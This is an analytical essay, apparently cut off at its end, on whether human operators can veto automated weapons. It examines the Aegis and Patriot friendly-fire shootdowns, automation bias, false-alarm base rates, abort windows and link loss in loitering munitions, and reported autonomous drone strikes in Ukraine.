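The crew of the cruiser probably did not deactivate the second missile. The more detailed accounts say it burned out and narrowly missed, and none mentions a command to destroy it. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the missile "deactivated before impact", which would be a successful last-moment veto if someone aboard had deactivated it.

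The two shots failed in different ways. The public accounts don't give the Aegis mode, but investigators called the captain's decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent", so a person chose to fire. The first jet was lost because of a bad approval based on bad information. The second survived by luck, after people with the authority to veto the shot had received at least some warning that the target was friendly.

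### Crew error or system design

In 1988, according to Time, leaks from the Vincennes inquiry put the blame on the men rather than the machines. The finished report supports part of that. Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed and its data were accurate, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on those data. But Fogarty concluded that nobody in the Navy had been negligent, and recommended no discipline. Crist issued a private letter of censure to the air warfare officer who had passed on the false altitude, and the secretary of defense had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice.

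The reviewers disagreed over whether the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely that this information alone would have decided the outcome, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. He also argued that without the F-14 label, the track would have stayed "assumed hostile" and the crew would probably have acted the same way.

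If Crowe was right, correcting the crew's mistakes might not have saved the airliner. In that case, the danger was in treating any unidentified aircraft as hostile if it came from that airfield, flew towards the ship and did not answer. But the airliner's silence was weak evidence of hostility. Fogarty thought that the pilot, busy with take-off and two air traffic controllers, was probably not listening to the distress frequency. He also found that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

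With more automation, the outcome would have depended even more on those rules, which the crew would have written beforehand. A doctrine statement that required a target to be descending would have spared the airliner, because Aegis's data correctly showed it climbing. If a statement had covered any unidentified aircraft closing within 20 miles, Aegis would have shot the airliner down about a minute and a half earlier.

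The equipment also made the crew's mistakes easier to commit. Rogers and his senior officers worked from four large screens that could not show altitude in real time. To see whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to read a number from a smaller display, remember it and compare it with a later reading. The IFF equipment could keep receiving signals from one place while its operator tracked an aircraft elsewhere. Fogarty recommended looking at changes to both the displays and the IFF equipment, and Crowe wanted the large screens to show "ascending" or "descending". These recommendations suggest that the crew was not solely at fault. The shootdown prompted years of research on better displays.

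*Machine Failing*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, examines how the US military acquires software, using the Vincennes as one of four cases. The military usually follows a fixed sequence of requirements, design, development, testing and use. Operators mostly comment at the testing stage, when changes are expensive and the basic design is settled. The article argues that this leads to confusing displays, hides weaknesses that users could have pointed out and leaves known faults in place. It also argues that meeting a specification is not enough to make software successful, since the system can still fail its users.

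Aegis's design was part of the problem, even if the system "worked as designed", but it doesn't fully explain the shootdown. The air warfare officer could have checked the altitude by glancing at the display in front of him, and the officer who called out "possible COMAIR" read the climb correctly with the same ship's equipment. The purchasing process can explain why the altitude was hard to see, but not why someone repeatedly reported the reverse of what his display would have shown. Stress, the gunboat fight and the expectation of an attack explain that better. In the previous month, American ships in the area had issued 150 challenges to aircraft, only two of them to airliners, which may have taught crews to expect that a challenged aircraft was military.

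The evidence that software was at fault is stronger for the Gettysburg. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the shootdown, according to TWZ. This kind of fault undermines a veto because it gives no warning. Unless operators know that IFF is down, they will take a missing reply as a reason to fire instead of disregarding it.

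The crew's conduct still mattered. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting, and the Gettysburg was unusual in shooting down a friendly jet, so a widespread software fault can't be the whole explanation. Its sailors had seen IFF fail often enough to be wary of it. Investigators concluded that the captain could have understood and reduced the risks from both the faulty equipment and the undertrained watch. That seems fair for the faults he knew about, but less so for a failure his watch team hadn't noticed that night. He left the ship in January 2025, but The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour, so his departure doesn't show how much the Navy blamed him.

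The two crews also made nearly opposite mistakes about what to trust. On the Vincennes, officers believed what their colleagues said even though the computer had the correct altitude. On the Gettysburg, investigators found that people throughout the chain of command had relied too much on information from the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). Telling crews to trust Aegis more would have helped in 1988 but done harm in 2024. Both crews lacked a quick way to check one source against another before firing.

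Of the failures that night, the strike group's silence is the one software explains least, because after the radio call nobody needed working IFF to suspect a mistake. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), points to a lack of joint training, of cohesion across the group and of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means pressing an objection until someone deals with it. The officer who raised a doubt on the Vincennes didn't do that either. The Navy has since started 15 training initiatives alongside the software repairs. The public version of the investigation doesn't make clear whether any of them requires a particular officer to order hold fire as soon as a pilot reports being shot at.

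## Why did Patriot crews not stop the shots at friendly aircraft?

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq because the system displayed incoming missiles that did not exist and the crews believed it. The error began in the equipment, unlike on the Vincennes, where people misreported an altitude that the computer had right. A Patriot crew could therefore have stopped the shot only by doubting the screen, but the crews had little outside information to check it against and had learned in training to trust it. In one case, the officer who triggered the launch probably did not know he was doing so.

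### What the crew decides and what the computer decides first

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where a small crew watches the tracks of aircraft and missiles. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries from its own command centre, where an officer called the tactical director runs the air battle. Above them, an Air Force authority normally gives permission to engage. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, Patriot was deployed in 2003 to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft. The board adds that a battery could fire without that permission to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

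The computer labels tracks by their flight profile and other signs, including whether the object answers an IFF query. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes this labelling as separate from firing. A person can label each track by hand or leave it to the system. So even in semi-automatic mode, where firing needs approval, the crew may be deciding whether to fire at an object that only the computer has identified.

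Patriot's automatic mode leaves the crew only a veto. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, recalls a contractor's engineer explaining that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, where there are more friendly aircraft to confuse with missiles. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, the official guidance was not to use the automatic mode.

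The Gulf War of 1991 reversed that advice. Iraqi Scud missiles left too little time for a person to take part in each step, so crews switched to automatic mode, and the Army was very pleased with the results. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default. Hawley mainly objects that automatic mode is nearly all or nothing. Once it is on, operators have few chances to influence what the system does next.

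### The Tornado, 22 March

At 23:48 GMT on 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and the navigator. The local time was 2:48 a.m. on 23 March, the date some press accounts use.

The RAF's board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them (summarised in Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004). They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) interrogation and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and their rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence, so they did.

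The summary doesn't name the mode, but it says the crew launched the missile, which suggests the system was in semi-automatic mode. That would fit the CSET report, which says that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in this mode and a person confirmed the shot. If so, the system would not have fired on the Tornado unless the crew acted.

Patriot's computer labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile because the aircraft had just begun its descent and its flight path matched the computer's criteria for one. Those criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. An IFF reply would have prevented the label, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. There were procedures for aircraft without working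 IFF, but the Tornado's crew did not know they needed them.

The battery was also short of equipment. Its communications gear was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a crew with the wider air picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF set. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simple form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, although its equipment for the encrypted Mode 4 was working. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but having them would have made no difference if the power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set.

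The board also found that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. Waiting had given the captain of the Vincennes more false reports, but here it would probably have corrected the mistake without anyone having to spot it. But Patriot crews learned to react quickly and engage early, and their training had covered generic threats rather than how to recognise a false alarm. Waiting would also have put the crew's own radar at risk if the missile had been real.

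Nobody faced discipline. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The defence minister Caplin (2004) said in a statement to the British parliament that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. A crew can follow such rules and never use its power to refuse, because under them the computer's label and a missing IFF reply are sufficient grounds to shoot.

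### The F-16, 24 March

In the next incident, on 24 March, a Patriot battery's radar locked onto a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to a Central Command spokesman quoted in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board says the Americans in the air believed the battery was the enemy's. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, defended the pilot in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, saying he probably knew a missile radar was tracking him but may not have known whose it was.

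The public official accounts don't cover what the battery's crew saw, how long they had or which mode the battery was in. The Los Angeles Times reports that the battery locked on in preparation for firing. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* counts the incident among the times a Patriot failed to tell friend from enemy. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) says the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. It cites no source, so the claim is weak evidence. If it is true, the battery was in a mode that relies on a person to veto shots, and nobody was there to do so.

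### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any shot. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. No launcher could fire until somebody returned it to ready, which in effect added an approval step. The weakness was that the command for this step did not refer to firing.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18C back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk when a Patriot missile killed him near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays Central Command's summary. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which designated it a missile track. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and decided that it was the target. The reports made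 all three crews more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles fired.

Hawley describes the final order differently. In his account the tactical director said, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The director either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

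The accounts also disagree about what the radars had detected. Central Command's summary says that the crews mistook the jet for a missile, as does Hawley's earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). In 2017 he wrote instead that electromagnetic interference had created a false missile track. The interceptor flew towards it, switched on its seeker to look for a ballistic missile, and found White's jet.

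The later version explains more. The Washington Post noted that Central Command never said how operators could confuse a plane with a much faster missile. If the radar displayed a false track, they would not have had to confuse the two. The batteries' agreement would also not confirm that the track was real if the same interference affected both radars, because the second report would repeat the first error. But this version comes from one man writing 14 years later, though he had read inquiry documents and interviewed people who knew the case.

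The public accounts give no figure for how long the crews had to stop a shot. The director's order moved the launchers from standby to ready, which meant that the batteries would now fire, rather than hold fire, if nobody acted. Someone who thinks the system is still waiting for permission has no reason to hurry to stop it.

The last chance to save the aircraft was to destroy the missile in flight, which Patriot crews can do. An Army board thought the director had enough evidence to do this and recommended reprimanding him. Hawley calls that hindsight bias. The evidence isn't public, so it is hard to judge, but the director would have had to realise that his order had started an engagement, reject a track that two batteries had reported and get an abort command through before the missile reached the aircraft. Central Command decided not to discipline anyone. Its inquiry found that soldiers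 had broken standard launch procedures, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but its public summary didn't say which ones.

### Trust, training and missing information

The Defense Science Board named three shortfalls behind the incidents. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Air defence systems shared far less data than people assumed, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The third shortfall was in Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software. Its protocol was largely automatic, and operators learned to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but many friendly aircraft were flying over Iraq.

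Hawley's research focused on how the Army had come to trust the system so much. It began when Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how crews could be alert at the right moment when the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In 2004 Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people and watched crews train.

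The shootdowns have been traced to decisions made years earlier. Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators without checking whether people could do it. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades had not fully fixed the problem, and warnings about it had not reached training or crew procedures. After 1991, crews believed that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. They practised drills until they could do them quickly, and the Army's board criticised this training for leaving out judgment. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key battery and battalion positions.

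Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. This helps to explain the Tornado shootdown, where the crew probably had to approve the shot and relied on the computer when they did. The label "semi-automatic" was accurate for the equipment but gave little indication of how much judgment the crew used in approving the shot.

Hawley is a good witness because he knew the system unusually well, but he is not neutral, because he had warned the Army about this problem in an unpublished 1992 paper and the shootdowns proved him right. His team also worked backwards from two known disasters and did not compare those crews with others that had seen a false track and held fire. Such cases may have been common. CBS-11 News (2004), a Texas television station whose reporter had travelled with a battery, found evidence that friendly aircraft were appearing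 on Patriot radars as incoming missiles. If crews correctly ignored dozens of these false tracks, they trusted the system less blindly than the two shootdowns suggest.

It is also difficult to tell whether the crew fired because they trusted the system or because they had little other information. The Patriot crew did interrogate the Tornado's IFF, but the lack of a reply misled them. A more sceptical crew would have had the same missing reply and the same poor view of the airspace, but they might have waited, which would probably have been enough to avoid the shootdown. Laboratory experiments can separate the two explanations better than an inquiry can, because experimenters can vary the operator's information while keeping the machine's advice the same.

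### Why most alarms could have been false

Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, compared with about 41,000 sorties, or individual flights, by coalition aircraft. Suppose that Patriot detects 99% of missiles and mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in every 1,000 sorties. Both rates are invented for illustration. The share of alarms that are real is then:

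real alarms / all alarms = (9 × 0.99) / (9 × 0.99 + 41,000 / 1,000) = 8.9 / 49.9 ≈ 18%

More than four in five alarms would be false, although the system misjudges only 0.1% of friendly flights. The answer depends heavily on the false alarm rate and on the number of missiles:

| Enemy missiles | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 per 1,000 sorties | 18% |
| 9 | 1 per 10,000 sorties | 68% |
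| 9 | 1 per 100,000 sorties | 96% |
| 900 | 1 per 1,000 sorties | 96% |

The system deserved little trust when it faced only nine missiles, but the crews would have been right to trust it if there had been 900 in the same month. The Defense Science Board made this point about the system's design for heavy attacks. Better detection would make little difference, since even lowering the detection rate from 99% to 90% reduces the 18% only to about 16%.

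Several batteries could see the same aircraft, so one false alarm per 1,000 sorties meant a lower rate per observation. The coalition had about 60 Patriot units. If each had observed every flight once, they would have made nearly 2.5 million observations, and 41 false alarms would be one in 60,000. With that many observations, even a very rare failure could lead to a shootdown, as the Defense Science Board says.

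The false alarm rate isn't public. Of the 11 engagements by American batteries, nine (82%) were against hostile missiles and two hit friendly aircraft. Those two amount to one wrong shot for every 20,500 sorties. The false alarm rate was at least that high, and higher if crews rejected any false alarms.

The number of real missiles is also uncertain. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot did not engage another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land. Counting them as real alarms raises the 18% to about 27%. All these figures are averages over a month, and an alarm just after another sensor has detected a launch is much more likely to be real than one on a quiet night.

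For the Tornado, the average probably overstated how reliable the alarm was. Central Command's list of Iraqi munitions, as reported by Arms Control Today, contains ballistic missiles, rockets and one cruise missile, but no anti-radiation missile. If Iraq fired none, every anti-radiation missile alarm was false, however accurate the system was. A crew that knew this would have had a good reason to wait, even without new information about the track.

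A crew may still be right to fire when an alarm is probably false. The coalition feared chemical warheads, and an 18% chance of one might justify firing if the other 82% were empty sky, but firing would be much harder to justify if they were friendly aircraft. A further check would help. One that cleared nine in ten false alarms while keeping every real one would raise the share of alarms that are real from 18% to 68%. The check has to be independent, though, and the second battery's report on 2 April may not have been.

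### What the Army and Air Force changed

After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often no time to get approval to fire at a ballistic missile. No more missiles came, so the change did the coalition no harm. The restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

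The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, sharing more data between systems, giving operators more control over a battery and creating safe return corridors for aircraft. The British recommendations, which dealt with the Tornado's side of the failure, were that every crew confirm by radio check after take-off that their IFF was answering, and that the cockpit show a warning for every kind of IFF failure. These measures would help a veto indirectly, by making it less likely that an aircraft that doesn't answer IFF is friendly.

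The Army added more oversight to its firing decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. Trainees now learn to question the system's labels, and Hawley thinks the most important change was accepting that the system can be wrong. But he reports that the Army had not substantially lengthened training and still moved people on before they became proficient. In tests of new software, crews kept making similar mistakes, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley complains that officials count a weapon as under human control if "a warm body" is at the controls.

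On current evidence, the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March 2026 was not a test of these changes. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM blamed Kuwaiti air defences but did not name the weapon. Press reports summarised in The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) attribute the losses to a Kuwaiti fighter jet instead of a ground battery. In September, Valduga wrote in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification.

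### Did the Navy manage automation better?

In their CSET report, Kahn and colleagues argue that Patriot and Aegis differed mainly in the organisations that used them. Both systems can similarly label tracks, recommend targets and fire unless an operator vetoes the shot. The Army made automatic engagement its default and trained crews to trust the system. The Navy involved several qualified sailors in identifying each track, even with automation on, and warned them that the equipment could fail. They see a bias towards the system in the Army and towards the human in the Navy.

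The comparison rules out a purely technical explanation, because if similar equipment leads to different habits, training and doctrine must matter. It gives much less support to the idea that the Navy's habits are safer, which Kahn and colleagues are careful not to claim. They point out that the Vincennes crew shot down an airliner despite its training. Their statement that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian goes too far, since military aircraft can also use the IFF mode in which the airliner was replying.

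One of their own examples also weakens the contrast. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and tells crews to get as many aircraft as possible to look at a silent contact. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, crews "must assume that the contact is an enemy". Under time pressure, the sceptical Navy crew therefore follows the same rule that led a Patriot crew to shoot down the Tornado and kill its crew.

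The CSET report came out in November 2024. A month later, the Gettysburg shot down a friendly F/A-18 (Fabey, *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*). Investigators found too much reliance on the ship's technology, a fault the CSET report associates with the Army. This suggests that a service that prefers human decisions can still rely too much on technology, though one incident doesn't show that the Navy's culture had changed.

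The two services also had different jobs. Patriot crews in 2003 mainly defended against ballistic missiles, which leave less time to respond than an airliner approaching at 385 knots. This partly explains the Army's preference for automatic mode. A fairer comparison would look at how both services handle the same type of target and how often their crews reject false tracks, but neither has published those figures.

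## Can a loitering munition be called off?

Operators can call off many loitering munitions during the final dive, as long as the munition has an abort command and the radio link still works. Other munitions attack with no human decision after launch, so operators can stop them only by not launching them.

A veto is in some ways easier with a loitering munition than in air defence. A warship's crew must decide before an incoming missile hits, but the crew of a loitering munition usually chooses when the dive starts and can keep it circling if in doubt. An abort may also waste less, because some of these weapons can land without exploding and fly again, according to Brookings' *loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*. The main difficulty is getting the stop command past terrain and enemy jamming to a weapon that may be tens of kilometres away.

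### Where the last human decision falls

The operator of an Israeli Harop can abort an attack even during the munition's dive, according to its maker's account, quoted in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023). The Harop flies itself to a holding area and circles. The operator watches its video, selects a target and orders the attack. The Harop then tracks the target and dives. After an aborted dive, the operator can attack again with the same munition.

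Makers and reporters describe similar controls on other weapons. Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (2023) says that the Hero-120 can go back to circling or fly to a recovery area after an abort. Popular Science's *Everything to know about Switchblades, the attack drones the US gave Ukraine* reports that operators can call off a Switchblade if they see that its target has gone. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2017) gives the most precise limit, reporting that the SkyStriker's operator can abort up to two seconds before impact. At its top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, the munition would then be about 100 metres from its target.

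With some munitions, the operator only has to pick the target. The maker of the Polish Warmate advertises a "fully autonomous attack mode" that uses video tracking against selected targets. The Switchblade can also follow a moving target without further steering. An operator can veto the choice of target before the software locks on, but stopping the dive after that takes a working link, which the Switchblade might lose partway down.

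The Harpy, an older Israeli weapon that hunts radars, needs even less from its operator. The crew sets an area and a range of radio frequencies, and the Harpy attacks a radar that matches. It can stay in the air for nine hours, so the last human decision may come long before the strike. The enemy has a better chance of stopping it than the crew does, because the Harpy breaks off its attack and returns to circling if the enemy switches off the radar.

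| Arrangement | Last human decision | What a person can veto | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator confirms the target and can abort (Harop, Hero-120) | Letting the dive continue | The attack on that target | Seconds before impact, if the link holds |
| Operator picks the target and software finishes (Warmate's automatic attack mode) | Choosing the target | The choice of target, and the dive if the link holds | Lock-on, or the loss of the link |
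| Weapon attacks a preset class (Harpy) | Launching into an area | The whole mission | Launch, unless that version has a data link |

As with Patriot, the operator's role can depend on the mode. The Mini Harpy, a smaller relative, can attack radars on its own using its radio seeker. When it uses its camera, it needs an operator's approval to attack, and the maker says the operator can stop the attack at any stage.

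### What the makers advertise

Bode and Watts surveyed 24 loitering munitions, a few of which never entered service. Manufacturers advertise most as needing a person to authorise each strike, and more than half have an abort function. All 24 appear to have some automated navigation. At least eight, including both sizes of Switchblade, also seem to have software that recognises targets or objects.

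They conclude that direct human control over each target is a widely accepted principle, but that the munitions appear to have a "latent capability" to find and strike targets without it. The second claim is probably too broad for the whole group, because navigation and tracking don't amount to choosing a target, and only a third of the sample showed signs of target recognition. For those eight, though, the approval step may be a software setting rather than a limit of the machine. Officials at AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, have said that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today".

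The survey relies on public material, much of it marketing, and Bode and Watts warn that they can't tell how armies use these weapons in combat. Makers also change their descriptions. In 2018 the Turkish company STM advertised that its Kargu-2 could "autonomously fire-and-forget" once the operator had entered a target's coordinates. After a 2021 United Nations report called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon, STM said in its material that an operator fully performs the strike. Each description could be true of a different mode, but a buyer or an arms inspector couldn't tell from the brochures which mode a soldier would use.

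### How long an operator has during the dive

Suppose that a munition dives for 20 seconds and loses its link 6 seconds before impact. An abort command must arrive within the first 14 seconds, which is the veto window. If the video takes one second to reach the operator and the command takes another second to get back, the operator has 12 seconds to notice a mistake, judge it and press the button:

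20 − 6 − 2 = 12

The operator in the earlier air defence example, who took 10 seconds to notice and judge, would have two seconds to spare. If the link failed three seconds earlier, the operator would be one second too late.

The operator has the full 12 seconds only if the mistake is visible when the dive begins. But an abort function is also meant for changes on the ground, such as a civilian walking into view. If the operator needs five seconds to notice and judge the change, the command arrives seven seconds after the civilian appears. The abort therefore works only if the civilian appears in the first seven seconds of the dive, which leaves 13 seconds when the operator cannot react in time. A link that lasted until two seconds before impact would shorten that period to nine seconds.

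An operator controlling several munitions has much less time to call off each one. The Warmate's maker says one person can control up to ten at once for coordinated attacks. If all ten started this dive together, the operator would have an average of 1.2 seconds for each.

The link can fail even if nobody is jamming it. Bode and Watts note that small munitions such as the Switchblade use line-of-sight radio, and a dive can take the weapon behind hills or buildings. At long range, the Earth's curve can also block the signal. By the horizon formula used earlier for radar, an operator with an antenna two metres up would lose contact with a munition 40 km away, the Hero-120's advertised range, once it dropped below about 69 metres. In a steep dive, the operator might lose contact for only the last second or two, but in a shallow approach the gap could be much longer.

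A second team closer to the target could help. *About Loitering Munitions*, by UVision, the maker of the Hero series, describes one team launching the munition and handing control to another, which decides whether to continue or abort. The forward team may have a better radio path and perhaps its own view of the target. But the handover must finish before the dive, or each team may assume the other is watching.

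### Why jamming pushes designers towards autonomy

An enemy can deliberately break the link by jamming it. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls dependence on a continuous link the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. Most of them fall out of the sky or drift off course when they lose the link. If software can finish the attack, a nearby jammer no longer protects the target. AeroVironment's chief executive gave this reason for adding autonomy to the company's munitions.

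Drones that transmit no radio signals are harder to detect, which is another incentive to use them. They may also need fewer people. CSIS reports that it can take three to six people to hit a target with one small piloted drone.

If the link is lost, an attack that needs approval cannot go ahead, but one subject only to a veto can. A commander who is losing most drones to jamming therefore has a strong reason to stop requiring late approval. Jamming would then block the operator's veto too, even when the operator has just seen that the target is a civilian vehicle.

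Jamming doesn't justify every kind of autonomy. If it affects only the last kilometre of flight, a person can choose the target beforehand and software can steer the rest of the way. The argument for letting software choose the target is stronger when jamming covers the whole area or when nobody knows where the targets are before launch. Some drones avoid the problem by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which can carry an abort command despite radio jamming, but the cable limits their range and can snag or break.

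### What should happen when the link fails?

A designer has to decide in advance what the munition does when it loses contact. The main choices are to continue the attack, return to waiting or self-destruct.

**Continuing** the attack after the link fails makes most sense when a person has already confirmed the target and only seconds remain. If the target is a tank in an open field, the situation probably won't change in the last six seconds before impact. The case for continuing is much weaker in a town, or if the link fails several minutes before the attack.

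**Returning to waiting** gives the operator another chance if the link recovers. The Hero-120 already does this after an abort, and the Harpy does it after its target stops transmitting. The munition needs enough height to pull out of its dive, and the target may escape while it waits. An enemy could also keep jamming until the battery runs out, which takes about an hour for a Hero-120, so the designer still needs to decide what the munition does then.

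**Self-destruction** prevents an unsupervised attack and keeps the weapon out of enemy hands, but the warhead still explodes, and over a town it could kill the people the veto was supposed to protect. It would also let an enemy defeat every attack by jamming the link. A less dangerous option is to crash in an area that the crew chose as safe. The Harpy NG, a newer model, can do this if it doesn't find its target, although its crew can instead program it to attack a secondary one.

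The best default for lost contact depends on the stage of flight. A munition could return to waiting if it lost contact before a person confirmed the target, and continue its attack if it lost contact in the last few seconds. The long-standing US rule makes a similar distinction, barring semi-autonomous weapons that lose contact from picking a new target by themselves.

### Drones reported to have killed on their own

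The 2021 United Nations report said that Kargu-2s and other munitions in Libya had been programmed to attack without a data connection. Two reports published in 2026 describe specific deaths in Ukraine from drones that nobody could have called off.

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that in a test near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) puts the deaths at two or more. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke to New Scientist. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him saying there was "no connection to the drone at all" and no video. He also said his company had not repeated the test.

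If he is right, the last chance for a veto came before someone switched the drones into this mode. That person was approving an attack on anything the drones found in the area, including a soldier trying to surrender or a civilian who had stayed behind. This is a much broader approval than launching a Harpy, which attacks only radars.

The evidence is thin, however. Ukraine has not confirmed the test, and Kokhanovskyy is in the drone business, so he may gain from a reputation for advanced technology. Small Wars Journal doesn't explain how anyone confirmed the deaths without a video feed, though another drone could have been watching. It points out that weapons like these may leave no operator logs or video to check afterwards.

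The evidence is better for a Russian strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, says that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Ukrainian investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers in the wreckage, but no antennas for contacting an operator. The data was unencrypted, and they said the code showed which kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack.

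As they reconstruct it, operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where it was to pick out a target such as a propane tank by itself. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around a building on the way and exploded nearby.

Most of this account comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are not neutral. Reporters photographed the computers from two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. A missing antenna is still strong evidence that nobody was steering at the end, and it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the code.

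*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) and Meduza both call the drone fully autonomous. That is accurate for the final approach, but people chose the petrol station as the target. The deaths also seem to have resulted from the drone failing to avoid a building, rather than from the software selecting those three people as targets. An operator with live video and an abort command might have prevented the deaths, but only if willing to abort, and the operators had already chosen to attack a petrol station in a city.

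Shortly before the Zaporizhzhia report, CSIS wrote in its paper that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a single drone that can take a goal, plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find and identify a target and choose how to strike it. It also wrote that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine, which is hard to reconcile with the first statement unless "fully autonomous" is a less demanding standard. According to The Insider, the paper's co-author Kateryna Bondar later called Zaporizhzhia the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

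The Zaporizhzhia drone doesn't clearly refute the stricter judgement, since people had programmed its destination and it couldn't get past a building. Kokhanovskyy's drones might come closer to refuting it, but he describes a single test rather than a fielded weapon. Meduza reports that armies have so far used machine vision at scale only to lock onto targets that an operator has already chosen. It also reports that Ukraine's former defence minister said the country was testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets.

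CSIS's standard is too demanding to be the important threshold for a veto, because a drone can be poor at planning and navigation and still be impossible to call off. The Harpy, with its radio seeker, was already impossible to call off decades ago. The same was apparently true of the drones at Zaporizhzhia, which had a camera, a computer costing a few hundred dollars and no antenna.

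## Should silence mean fire or hold?

Silence should mean fire only if holding would do more harm, on average, than firing. If the suspected threat is a missile heading for a crowded warship, that can be true even when the chance of a real attack is below 1%. If the track might be a full airliner, the chance may have to be above 90%.

The shorter the veto window, the more often the default determines whether the system fires. When the window is shorter than the operator's latency, as with the faster missile in the earlier worked example, the default determines this for every shot.

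### The threshold

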